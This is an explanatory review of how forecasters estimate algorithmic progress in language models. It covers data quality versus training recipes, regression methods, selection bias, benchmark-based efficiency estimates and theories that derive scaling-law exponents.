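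### How much past progress came from data?

Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls Millidge's argument the best one for that view. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to perform, and leading companies spend billions of dollars on data. Ho finds the case strongest for synthetic data and distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a better one. DistilBERT, a small model trained this way, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

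Ho still doubts that better data accounts for all the measured progress, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data also find very fast progress. But he thinks better data explains recent gains better than scale-dependent algorithms do, since capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts much of Millidge's argument and applies it to nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 at about a six-hundredth of the training cost. It suggests that better data might account for a factor of 8, cheaper hardware for 6, better learning algorithms for 5 and engineering optimizations for 2.5. These factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses.

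Better data could have contributed more than the gap between Gundlach and colleagues' total and Ho and colleagues' total, because both totals concern loss on text. Better data often improves answers to mathematics or coding questions far more than the prediction of ordinary web pages, so most of its effect could be missing from both totals.

An experiment published in September 2026 tested this more directly by combining old and new training recipes with old and new corpora, using one public recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, whose text a classifier selected as likely to improve a model. Each run used 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and the experiment compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.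 At 10^19 FLOP, changing the corpus gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0× and changing the recipe gave 3.7×.

The experimenters concluded that the gains from the recipe and the corpus are mostly independent. At 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, adding one number for the recipe to one for the corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. But if the gains were independent when measured in compute, they would multiply to about 44×. When the experimenters changed both together, they measured a gain of 1.57× a year (error range 1.49× to 1.65×), which compounds to only about 15× over six years (11× to 20×).

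Effects that add in benchmark score multiply in compute only if, as compute grows, the score rises at the same rate for every combination of recipe and corpus. If the score rose 1.4 times as fast for the newest recipe and corpus together, the same additive effects would give 15× instead of 44×. Noise and interactions between recipe and data could also contribute to the gap, since the experimenters trained each cell of the grid only once and the additive model leaves 12% of the variation unexplained. Whatever the cause, the share of the gain attributed to each change depends on which comes first. If the corpus changes first, it gives 12× and the new recipe a further 1.25×. If the recipe changes first, it gives 3.7× and the new corpus a further 4× or so. The corpus contributes more in both cases, but only slightly more when the recipe changes first.

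If data did contribute this much, past efficiency growth may be harder to sustain. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that developers have so far improved data mainly by extracting knowledge that people already had, through filtering, expert demonstrations and practice tasks built from existing software. Once data matches the best human work, AI systems would have to use compute to create better examples themselves. Forethought expects a one-time slowdown at that point, but thinks it may be small because data in many areas has already come close to the human level without obviously slowing progress.

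### Does careful selection still help large models?

The experiment also provides little evidence about large training runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, fewer than even OpenWebText contains. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 18 trillion, or 2,000 passes over OpenWebText. The small-scale results therefore don't capture the benefit of newer corpora's larger size, and they may overstate the benefit of careful selection.

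Filtering trades quantity for quality, and the best amount of filtering depends on compute. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) showed this for models trained on captioned images. Keeping only the top 10% to 20% of the data worked best in short runs, but looser filters did better in runs up to 20 times as long, because strict filtering left too few examples and training repeated them too often.

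*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that language models can eventually do best on unfiltered data. It compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered text once they had trained for long enough. These larger models even benefited from extra documents with the words in random order, perhaps because such documents still show which words occur together.

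The gain from a filter therefore shrinks as compute grows and finally reverses. The reversal may be some way off, because larger collections of text take more compute to exploit. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook a standard filtered version after about one epoch when the pool held 670 million tokens, but only after ten epochs when it held 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues projected that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the crossover would come at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs to date. If compute grows 4.1 times a year, it would take more than five years to increase that much. The projection also extrapolates from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger.

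## Can past data separate compute gains from algorithmic gains?

Researchers can vary the training recipe and the compute budget separately in an experiment. Past data contain few such comparisons, because developers trained most of the largest models recently, with recent methods. To divide past progress between compute and better methods, forecasters usually fit a regression to published models, with one coefficient for compute and another for the date.

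Past data can separate the effects of compute and date only because compute budgets vary within each year. If log compute had risen exactly linearly with the date, the two effects would be impossible to separate. If the correlation between log compute and date is ρ, the standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(1 − ρ²) times what it would be with no correlation. That factor is 3.2 when ρ is 0.95 and 7.1 when it is 0.99. A fit that underestimates the effect of compute also tends to overestimate the effect of the date.

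### Wright's law and Moore's law

Technology forecasters met the same problem decades earlier. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aircraft falls as a power of the number already built. If Z is cumulative production, often called experience, Wright's law is

c = c₀·Z^(−b)

Forecasters also use a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year. If cumulative production grows exponentially, as Z₀·e^(gt), Wright's law becomes

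c = c₀·Z₀^(−b)·e^(−bgt)

which is Moore's law with a yearly rate of bg. For example, if each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20% and cumulative production grows 40% a year, cost falls by about 10% every year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) credits Sahal with first pointing this out in 1979.

A government that subsidises production will speed up the fall in cost if Wright's law describes the cause, but not if cost falls with time alone. Ordinary production data rarely show which is true, because cumulative production smooths out fluctuations in output and so is hard to distinguish from a steady trend over time. In contracts for the US Army Air Forces from January 1942 to January 1944, monthly growth in production averaged about 7% and typically varied by nearly 5 percentage points, while growth in cumulative production varied by only 0.6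 points.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down*, describe a model by the economist William Nordhaus in which both causes operate. Cost falls with experience at exponent b and also falls at a rate a each year for unrelated reasons. If demand grows at a rate d whatever the price, a regression of cost on experience alone finds an exponent of

b + a/d

This has the same form as κ(1 + g_A/g_C), the reduced-form exponent for scaling, with production growth in place of compute growth. But buyers usually buy more when prices fall, so falling cost also raises production. If demand has a price elasticity of ε, the fitted exponent becomes (a + bd)/(aε + d), which equals b only when cost has no separate downward trend.

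### How wartime production separated them

The Second World War gave economists an unusual chance to measure how time and experience each affect cost. American military orders depended much more on needs at the front than on price. They rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, so time, production and experience no longer moved together. When production slowed, cost should have kept falling at the same pace if it depended only on time, but more slowly if it depended only on experience.

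Ford's M-20 armoured car illustrates the break. Production began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car kept falling almost continuously, and its plot against cumulative production on logarithmic axes was nearly a straight line.

Lafond and colleagues collected 152 monthly records of labour productivity for aircraft, ships and vehicles, early and late unit costs for 523 products, and price indices for ten groups of military contracts. They attributed the fall in cost about equally to experience and to a separate time trend. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down* (2022), also divides the fall about equally between the two.

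This average includes some products that became much cheaper with experience and others that hardly did. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed. Some of the apparent effect of experience may also come from other things that grew with it, such as research and investment in machinery. The wartime data made it possible to separate product-specific effects from a general trend, but not to identify the mechanism behind either.

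### The founding study of language models

For language models, the founding study is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. In 2024 Ho and colleagues gathered 231 models with published losses on three standard collections of text: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. For the main fit they kept at most three models from any one paper. They assumed that efficiency grows exponentially with time and fitted

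L = (A/N^α)·e^(−α_t·T) + (B/D^β)·e^(−β_t·T)

where T is the number of years since a reference date, and α_t and β_t measure how fast each penalty falls as methods improve. A model's effective size then grows at a rate of α_t/α a year, its effective data at β_t/β, and its effective compute at the sum of the two. With the central estimates this is

0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040 ≈ 0.96

which means that effective compute grows about 2.6 times a year even if actual compute doesn't. By repeating the fit on resampled data, Ho and colleagues obtained a median halving time of 8.4 months for the compute needed to reach a given loss, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.4×.

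In the fitted estimates, almost all of the 0.96 comes from better use of data, but those estimates are too uncertain to support that conclusion. Neither yearly coefficient was reliably different from zero. When one rose in the resampled fits, the other fell, so the data determined their sum much better than either one alone. The study also couldn't separate the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text.

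Ho and colleagues tested 15 formulas, each with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients. They compared these 90 versions by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. The formula they chose has separate values of A and B for each test collection but the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. Its mean squared error was 0.0486, compared with 0.0485 for the formula with the lowest error, which had more parameters. The ten best versions together gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

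A formula that allowed both a time trend in efficiency and changing exponents did almost exactly as well as the chosen one, with an error of 0.0486. A formula in which only the exponents changed over time did much worse, with an error of 0.063, about the same as assuming no progress. Ho and colleagues concluded that changes in the exponents had contributed little.

This test may have been too restrictive to detect them. It set the changing exponent to α plus a constant times the logarithm of the year. If that means the calendar year, as the formula is written, the logarithm rises by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023. The fitted constants were at most about 0.01, so the exponent would change by at most about 0.00005 over that period. A steeper slope for Transformers could still appear as a time trend because, as Forethought notes, the growing advantage of one scale-dependent method can look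 like a steady supply of new methods.

Other choices changed the estimate much more. When Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with total compute, the fitted exponent fell to 0.004 and the estimated halving time fell to between one and five months. This fit attributed almost no improvement to compute, and therefore nearly all of it to time. They rejected this version with good reason, because it predicted held-out models very badly and treated a model with one parameter and 10^24 tokens as equal to one with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens.

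The estimated halving time also depended on how training data was counted. The main estimate counts the tokens in the dataset once. Counting every token a model saw, including repeats, gave a halving time of 3.5 months when models with an unknown number of epochs were excluded, and 9.1 months when those models were assumed to have trained for one epoch. Epoch AI later used updated data to calculate an interval of 1.5× to 64× a year for the study, far wider than the original, although the central estimate stayed at about 3×.

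### Nine years or eleven?

The study's best-known figure is a total efficiency gain of about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues give the period as 2014 to 2023, because the earliest model in their dataset with known training compute is from 2014. Gundlach and colleagues give it as 2012 to 2023, perhaps because the whole dataset begins in 2012.

The difference between nine and eleven years matters because the gains compound. A total gain of 22,000× works out to 3.0× a year over nine years but 2.5× a year over eleven. If the halving time is 8.4 months, the central estimate, the total gain would be about 7,400× after nine years and 54,000× after eleven.

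The choice of period also affects how the study compares with laboratory reconstructions of the same progress. At the central rate, the study's total would be 16 times Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360× over eleven years, but only about twice that figure over nine. The nine-year comparison may be fairer because the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, which account for most of the gain in the reconstruction, both came after 2014.

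The 22,000× total is an extrapolation, because no two models in the data differ in efficiency by even 10,000×. Ho and colleagues point out that such a pair was unlikely to exist, since nobody trained early designs with enormous amounts of compute. They warn that the extrapolation ignores scale-dependent improvements.

### Selection bias

Even when compute varies widely, the regression gives the right answer only if the quality of developers' methods in a given year is unrelated to how much compute or data they have. Otherwise, its estimate of algorithmic progress is biased, as Whitfill (2025) shows in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*.

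To keep the algebra simple, Whitfill assumes a very large model and no irreducible loss, so that only data matters. Let r be the true yearly growth in data efficiency. Let u be a developer's hidden advantage over the average for that year, which by definition has no trend over time. Then

ln L = constant − β·(ln D + r·T + u)

The regression includes D and T but not u. Suppose that among models from the same year, u is higher by s, on average, for each unit increase in ln D. Models with more data then do better for two reasons, and the regression attributes both to data:

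β̂ = β(1 + s)

Here β̂ is the fitted exponent and r̂ will be the fitted rate of progress. If datasets grow at a rate g, ln L really falls by β(g + r) a year on average. The fitted line has to fall at the same average rate, so

β̂(g + r̂) = β(g + r)

Combining the two equations gives

r̂ = (g + r)/(1 + s) − g

The regression therefore gets the total pace of progress right but divides it wrongly. If s is positive, it credits too much to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If s is negative, it overestimates it. (The formula requires s to be greater than −1, because otherwise more data would appear to be useless or harmful.)

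The value of s could be positive, because a company with an excellent data team may have both large datasets and good algorithms. It could also be negative, because a company with better algorithms may be able to lead with a modest dataset while a competitor uses more data to make up for weaker methods.

Whitfill simulated the bias using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' study, with the true exponent set to 0.37 and true progress to 45% a year. The regression estimate of progress was 16.5% a year when the correlation between log dataset size and hidden quality was +0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. (These three continuous rates are equivalent to yearly gains of 1.57×, 1.18× and 2.53×, respectively.) Both results match the formula if datasets grew about 2.6-fold a year (g = 0.95) and s was about ±0.25. The size of the bias depends on how much hidden quality varies, which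 Whitfill had to assume.

### Was progress overstated ninefold?

Whitfill suggests a rough way to estimate the actual bias. β is about 0.37 in experiments with a fixed recipe, where selection can't affect it, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly coefficient divided by β, so if their β is nine times too small, their estimated rate is nine times too large, and data efficiency grew by about 10% a year instead of 2.5-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

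One such reason is that the experimental exponent describes the reducible loss, while Ho and colleagues' exponent describes the whole loss, including the irreducible part. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, fitting a power law without an irreducible term is enough to lower the exponent from 0.37 to about 0.07 between 10^9 and 10^11 tokens. It also lowers the yearly coefficient in about the same proportion, because a given fall in reducible loss is a smaller percentage of the whole loss whether it comes from data or from better methods. The ratio of the two, which is the rate of progress, therefore hardly changes. The ninefold correction divides a yearly coefficient for the whole loss by an exponent for the reducible loss, so the result isn't a meaningful rate.

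Ho and colleagues doubt that the missing floor explains their low exponents. When they added a floor to the formula, its fitted value was about zero, the exponents stayed low at 0.068 and 0.040, and the halving time was 8.8 months. But a floor of zero is equivalent to no floor, so the check mainly shows that these data can't locate the floor. Ho and colleagues prefer to explain the low exponents by the range of their data. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and over much of that range the Kaplan and Chinchilla curves have similar slopes. That explanation is compatible with a missing floor, because curves with and without one can stay close over a limited range.

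Whitfill's own equations also rule out selection as the full explanation. Ho and colleagues' estimates, together with g = 0.95, imply that the loss fell by about 7% a year in total:

0.040 × (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.074

If the true exponent for the whole loss had been 0.37, the growth of datasets alone would have cut the loss by about 30% a year. For the loss to have fallen as slowly as it did, methods would have had to get much worse every year. Unless methods were getting worse, the true exponent in this simplified model was at most about 0.078.

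Selection could still have a large effect within that limit. An exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.04 would lower the estimated growth in data efficiency from about 2.5× to 1.7× a year, and an exponent of 0.078 would imply no progress. The evidence doesn't support a ninefold correction, but nobody has measured the selection, so we don't know whether a smaller correction is needed or in which direction.

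### Fixing the compute slope first

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by estimating the return to compute separately. They used their combined capability score, S, and assumed

S = k·ln C + b

where k is the gain from compute and b measures the quality of a model's methods and data. They estimated k within families of models that shared a training recipe, so that methods couldn't improve along with compute. Then they applied it to models at the frontier of capability and measured how fast b rose.

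They had enough data for only three families, all made by Meta. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The separate families gave very different answers:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain | Total yearly rise in capability if compute grows 4.1× |
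|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 0.57 |

The last column is the rise in b plus the contribution of compute, k·ln 4.1. All three totals are close to the observed 0.55 units a year. As with the regression on loss, the data determine the total pace fairly well, and the compute slope determines how much of it counts as algorithmic progress.

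Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 estimate least but found no strong reason to exclude it. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so its slope probably understates what compute achieves when data also grows, which would make its 20× estimate too high. Across the three families, the uncertainty range is 1× to 50× a year. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×. Both estimates assume that better methods never change k.

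### Holding capability fixed

Another approach needs no compute slope. In an analysis for MIRI, Aaron Scher picks a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and finds the first model to reach it. He then tracks the fall over time in the least training compute used to reach that score. He repeats this at five-point intervals, which gives a separate trend for each capability level.

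The median trend for models from 2023 to 2025 was 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the levels Scher considered more reliable was 57×. But the trends ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. The fastest began with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, and continued with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level about a week later with far less. Methods hadn't improved that much in a week. Scher's results didn't depend only on such cases, though. Excluding Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowered the weighted average to 44× and left the median at 16×.

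Ho and colleagues had made a similar check in their 2024 study. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, but for Megatron-LM, another early model, it halved only every 14.9 months. They considered the method too sensitive to the choice of reference model to rely on.

Holding capability fixed also measures something slightly different, which Scher calls catch-up progress. This is how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. They can train on the outputs of the model they are trying to match, which a developer at the frontier can't do. A commenter added that newer models may score higher partly because they were trained for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models use more compute when answering, which training compute doesn't include. Picking the model that used the least training compute at each capability level also favours models whose compute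 has been underestimated. Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress is 20× a year, slightly above the median trend but well below the weighted average.

### Comparing the yearly rates

In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho put software progress at about 10× a year. Unlike the 2024 study, this includes post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. The main estimates compare as follows:

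| Estimate | Evidence | How it separates compute from methods | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of 231 models, 2012 to 2023 | Time trend in a regression | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.4× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, *Rosetta Stone* | Combined benchmark scores | Compute slope from three Llama families | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
| Scher for MIRI | Benchmark scores, 2023 to 2025 | Least compute at a fixed score | 20× (overall judgement) | 2× to 200× (80%) |
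| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | Review of earlier estimates | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining and measures loss on ordinary text, so it misses most of the gains from reasoning training and task-specific data. Progress may also have sped up since 2023. An estimate of about 3.5× a year based on time horizons is closer to the 2024 figure, even though it covers recent models.

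Ho argues that progress of several times a year is credible because different methods all give estimates of that size. He also notes that the open model gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with the same training compute, which suggests a gain of 2× to 5× a year. The agreement between methods is some evidence that progress has been fast, but the estimates aren't independent. Several rely on Epoch AI's figures for training compute, and Whitfill's objection applies to nearly all of them. The three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* agree more closely, but one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive and another is based on the falling price of using models, not the compute needed to train them.

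### What random assignment or an outside shock would add

Past data includes almost no old methods trained with modern amounts of compute, so forecasters can't observe how much a better method gains at the scale they care about. Research on SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, shows how an experiment can fill this gap. Ho and colleagues report that Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran modern solvers on computers from 1999 and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so better software had contributed about as much as better hardware.

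For language models, the equivalent experiment would train old and new recipes at several randomly assigned compute budgets, so that a developer's skill could not influence how much compute a recipe received. The slope within each recipe would give κ, and the distance between recipes would give the efficiency gain. If that distance changed with compute, the gain would depend on scale. Existing experiments of this kind are small, and an old recipe would need careful tuning at a scale its designers never used.

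Whitfill's alternative is to use an instrument, something that changes developers' compute without otherwise affecting the quality of their models. Suppose a random half of developers received their chips late and had to train with half the planned compute. If their reducible loss were 11% higher than the other developers', κ would be ln 1.11/ln 2, or about 0.15. Better developers would be equally likely to fall in either group, so hidden differences in developer quality would cancel out on average.

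What researchers can learn from a real compute shortage depends on how long it lasts. A delay just before a training run leaves little time to change the recipe, so it mainly helps estimate κ. A shortage lasting years would also change the pace of research, so its effects would no longer come from training compute alone. If researchers already had an estimate of κ from elsewhere, they could use such a shortage to study how algorithmic progress responds to scarcer compute. The wartime study could average over hundreds of products, but only a few companies train frontier models, and a shock that reached all of them at once would leave no unaffected group for comparison.

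## Do theories of scaling predict the fitted exponents?

Experiments and regressions can measure an exponent, but a forecaster also needs some idea of what determines it to judge which future changes would alter it. An exponent determined by the structure of the training text should stay the same under a new optimizer but might change with a new corpus, while one determined by the architecture could change with a new architecture but not with a new corpus. Several theories now derive exponents for language models, and they disagree about which changes matter. Below, α is the exponent for model size and β the exponent for data, as in the Chinchilla formula.

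### The dimension of the data

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, treat learning as filling in a smooth surface from scattered points. A photograph may contain thousands of pixel values, but real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. Call that number d, the dimension of the data. Halving the gaps between neighbouring training examples takes 2^d times as many examples, so the distance from a new example to the nearest known one shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the error grows as the nth power of that distance, then

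L − E ∝ D^(−n/d)

If a network approximates the surface well with flat pieces, n is generally at least 4. The same argument applies to parameters, which the network uses to divide the surface into regions. Taking n = 4 gives α = β = 4/d, so the compute exponent κ is 2/d.

To test this, Bahri and colleagues had one network generate the data for another, which let them choose d. The exponents closely matched 4/d. On standard image collections the relation was much less clear. Adding noise to the images strongly affected the data exponent, but merging 100 image categories into broader groups did not visibly change it.

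For language, an α of 0.34 would imply about 12 dimensions, but this explains little unless somebody measures the dimension independently. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) point out in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that sequences of separate tokens have no obvious smooth surface whose dimension could be measured.

### Discrete skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a model learns separate skills or facts, each of which it either has or lacks, starting with the most useful. The kth most common skill helps with a share of predictions

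p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α))

Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, called Zipf's law. If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, the reducible loss of a model with the first n skills is proportional to the total frequency of the skills it lacks, and so to n^(−α). If every skill also uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the size exponent is α.

For data, suppose that a model needs τ examples to learn a skill. The rarest skill it can learn from D tokens satisfies D·p_n = τ, so n ∝ D^(1/(1+α)). Putting this into n^(−α) gives

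β = α/(1+α)

The result is the same when a model sees each token only once, provided the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. Marcus Hutter had derived the same data exponent in 2021 from a simpler model.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task from 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed this pattern with α = 0.4. Networks did learn the common subtasks first, and the sudden improvements on individual subtasks averaged out to a smooth power law. But as training steps increased, the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, partly because rare subtasks took less time to learn than the theory assumes.

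They also looked for skills in Pythia, a family of open language models. They grouped 10,000 correctly predicted tokens by how similarly they would change the smallest model's parameters, and many groups reflected a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered list. Group size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 expected from the measured size exponent of 0.083. They put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, so the agreement is weak evidence. Barkeshli and colleagues found that including an irreducible loss in the fit would nearly double the exponent of 0.083. The expected slope would then be about −1.15, but the difference from −1.08 is smaller than the uncertainty.

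Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) combines this theory with the dimension-based one. In the combined theory, either the frequencies of skills or the dimension of the data can limit learning, and whichever gives slower improvement determines the exponent.

### Testing the skills theory on Chinchilla

The relation β = α/(1+α) is useful because researchers can test it without identifying a single skill. Chinchilla's published α of 0.34 gives

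β = 0.34/1.34 ≈ 0.25

which is fairly close to the published 0.28. The refitted α of 0.35 gives 0.26, but the refitted β is 0.37. Uncertainty in α can't close this gap, because changing α by 0.02 moves the prediction by only 0.01. A β of 0.37 would require an α of 0.59.

The conclusion therefore depends on which fit is used, and the refit deserves more weight because the original fitting program stopped too early. The theory also requires β to be smaller than α, but in the refit they are about equal, as the dimension-based theory predicts.

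Barkeshli and colleagues provide further cases. They trained two-layer transformers on web text and on simpler artificial text, some of it generated by small transformers and some from a table of which token follows which. Their exponents are averages over separate fits:

| Training text | α | β predicted from α | β measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, published constants | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
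| Chinchilla, refitted constants | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Web text | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Text from a table of token pairs | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The measured β is higher than predicted in every row. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted Chinchilla's runs separately for each model size, β ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, so using a single β for all model sizes may be a simplification.

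The relation β = α/(1+α) can be checked against the best split of compute without relying on the disputed constants. If the relation holds, the best model size grows as C^(1/(2+α)). With an α of 0.34, model size grows as C^0.43 and the number of tokens as C^0.57, so each tenfold increase in compute should raise the best number of tokens per parameter by about 40%. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and tokens grow at nearly equal rates, using methods that don't use the five-constant formula. Barkeshli and colleagues found exponents of 0.48 and 0.50 when they replaced the formula with a neural network trained to predict the losses.

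This evidence counts against the relation between α and β more than against the idea that skills are discrete. If the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to p_k^(−s), the relation becomes β = α/(s(1+α)), and an s of about 0.7 reproduces the refit. In the artificial task, s was 0.81. But if s is adjustable, the theory no longer predicts β from α alone. Michaud and colleagues themselves judged the exponents in earlier studies too messy to settle the matter.

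### The statistics of language

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate β from two properties of a text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text. They assume that the correlation between tokens n apart falls as n^(−δ), and that the uncertainty after seeing n preceding tokens approaches its limit as n^(−γ).

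A corpus of D tokens determines any correlation only to within a random error of about D^(−1/2). A model can't learn from a correlation weaker than this error, so the longest distance it can use, n\*, satisfies n\*^(−δ) = D^(−1/2). That gives

n\* ∝ D^(1/(2δ))

If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its reducible loss is the uncertainty that remains beyond it, n\*^(−γ), and so

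β = γ/(2δ)

On TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, γ was 0.325 and δ was 0.88, which gives a β of 0.185. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ was 0.265 and δ was 0.94, which gives a β of 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the slopes were consistent with both predictions.

They couldn't measure γ by counting, because almost every long passage occurs only once. They estimated it from how a trained model's loss fell as the preceding text got longer. The prediction therefore depends partly on trained models, but not on the curve of loss against data that it is meant to predict. Several kinds of model, including some that weren't transformers, gave consistent values of γ.

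Both predictions are well below Chinchilla's data exponent. Halving the data penalty would take about 42 times as much text at an exponent of 0.185, but only 6.5 times as much at 0.37. Part of the difference may arise because Cagnetta and colleagues appear to have fitted their slopes without subtracting an irreducible loss. Their models also used links spanning only a few tens of tokens. In the Wikipedia text, correlations follow a different slope beyond about 32 tokens, so on this theory β should change once a model has enough data to use longer links.

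Dębowski's *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also starts from language, deriving scaling from Zipf's law through the growth of vocabulary with text length and the growth of a text's total information. It explains why a power law might arise but leaves the values of the exponents to later work.

### Exponents that don't depend on the data

The loss can follow a power law even when the data doesn't contain one. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers to predict random walks on a graph of about 8,000 nodes connected at random. Neither the graph nor the walks contained a power law, but the loss still followed one, with exponents α of about 1.03 and β of about 0.75.

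*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes a mechanism that depends little on the data. A language model represents each concept as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the model's width. It has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The squared overlap between two directions is typically about 1/m, and the resulting errors make the loss fall as 1/m too.

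In their small test networks, this held for many distributions of concept frequency. The exponent grew only when a few concepts were far more common than the rest. When they forced the networks to represent only the most common concepts, without overlap, the exponent again depended on the frequencies, as in the skills theory. In four families of real language models with up to 70 billion parameters, loss fell as width increased, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, slightly below the predicted 1.

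This theory alone doesn't give α, because models also grow deeper, and it doesn't cover data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, add both:

L = L₀ + a/τ^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ

Here ℓ is the number of layers, L₀ is the irreducible loss, and τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The depth term assumes that layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. The exponent of 1/3 comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As the predictions become more confident, each training step makes smaller corrections, and the loss falls more slowly.

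A model of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. At the best shape, width and depth grow in proportion, so each grows as N^(1/3), and α is 1/3. If τ is proportional to the number of tokens, β is also 1/3, and κ is 1/6. Halving the reducible loss then takes 64 times the compute, compared with about 90 times under Chinchilla's published constants and 49 times under the refitted ones.

Liu and Gore found that their formula fitted Pythia, the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and the Farseer models. When they let the time exponent vary for four Pythia models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. The evidence on width and depth is weaker because they estimated three constants from only six Pythia models.

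The experiments with simplified text are harder to reconcile with fixed exponents, because α fell from 0.98 to 0.50 as the text became more complex. Liu and Gore claim the formula only for large, well-trained models, though, and a two-layer transformer may fall outside that range. Mixture-of-experts models are a more relevant problem. Liu and Gore say these models should change the constants but not the exponents if the mechanisms stay the same, whereas Tian and colleagues found that the models' advantage over dense models grows as a power of compute.

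### Why would LSTMs and Transformers differ?

The exponent depends on more than the data. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers trained on the same text. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that α on web text rose from about 0.35 to about 0.5 when they changed how a network's initial weights and learning rates scale with its width. They call this result preliminary, and they also changed the batch size and passage length.

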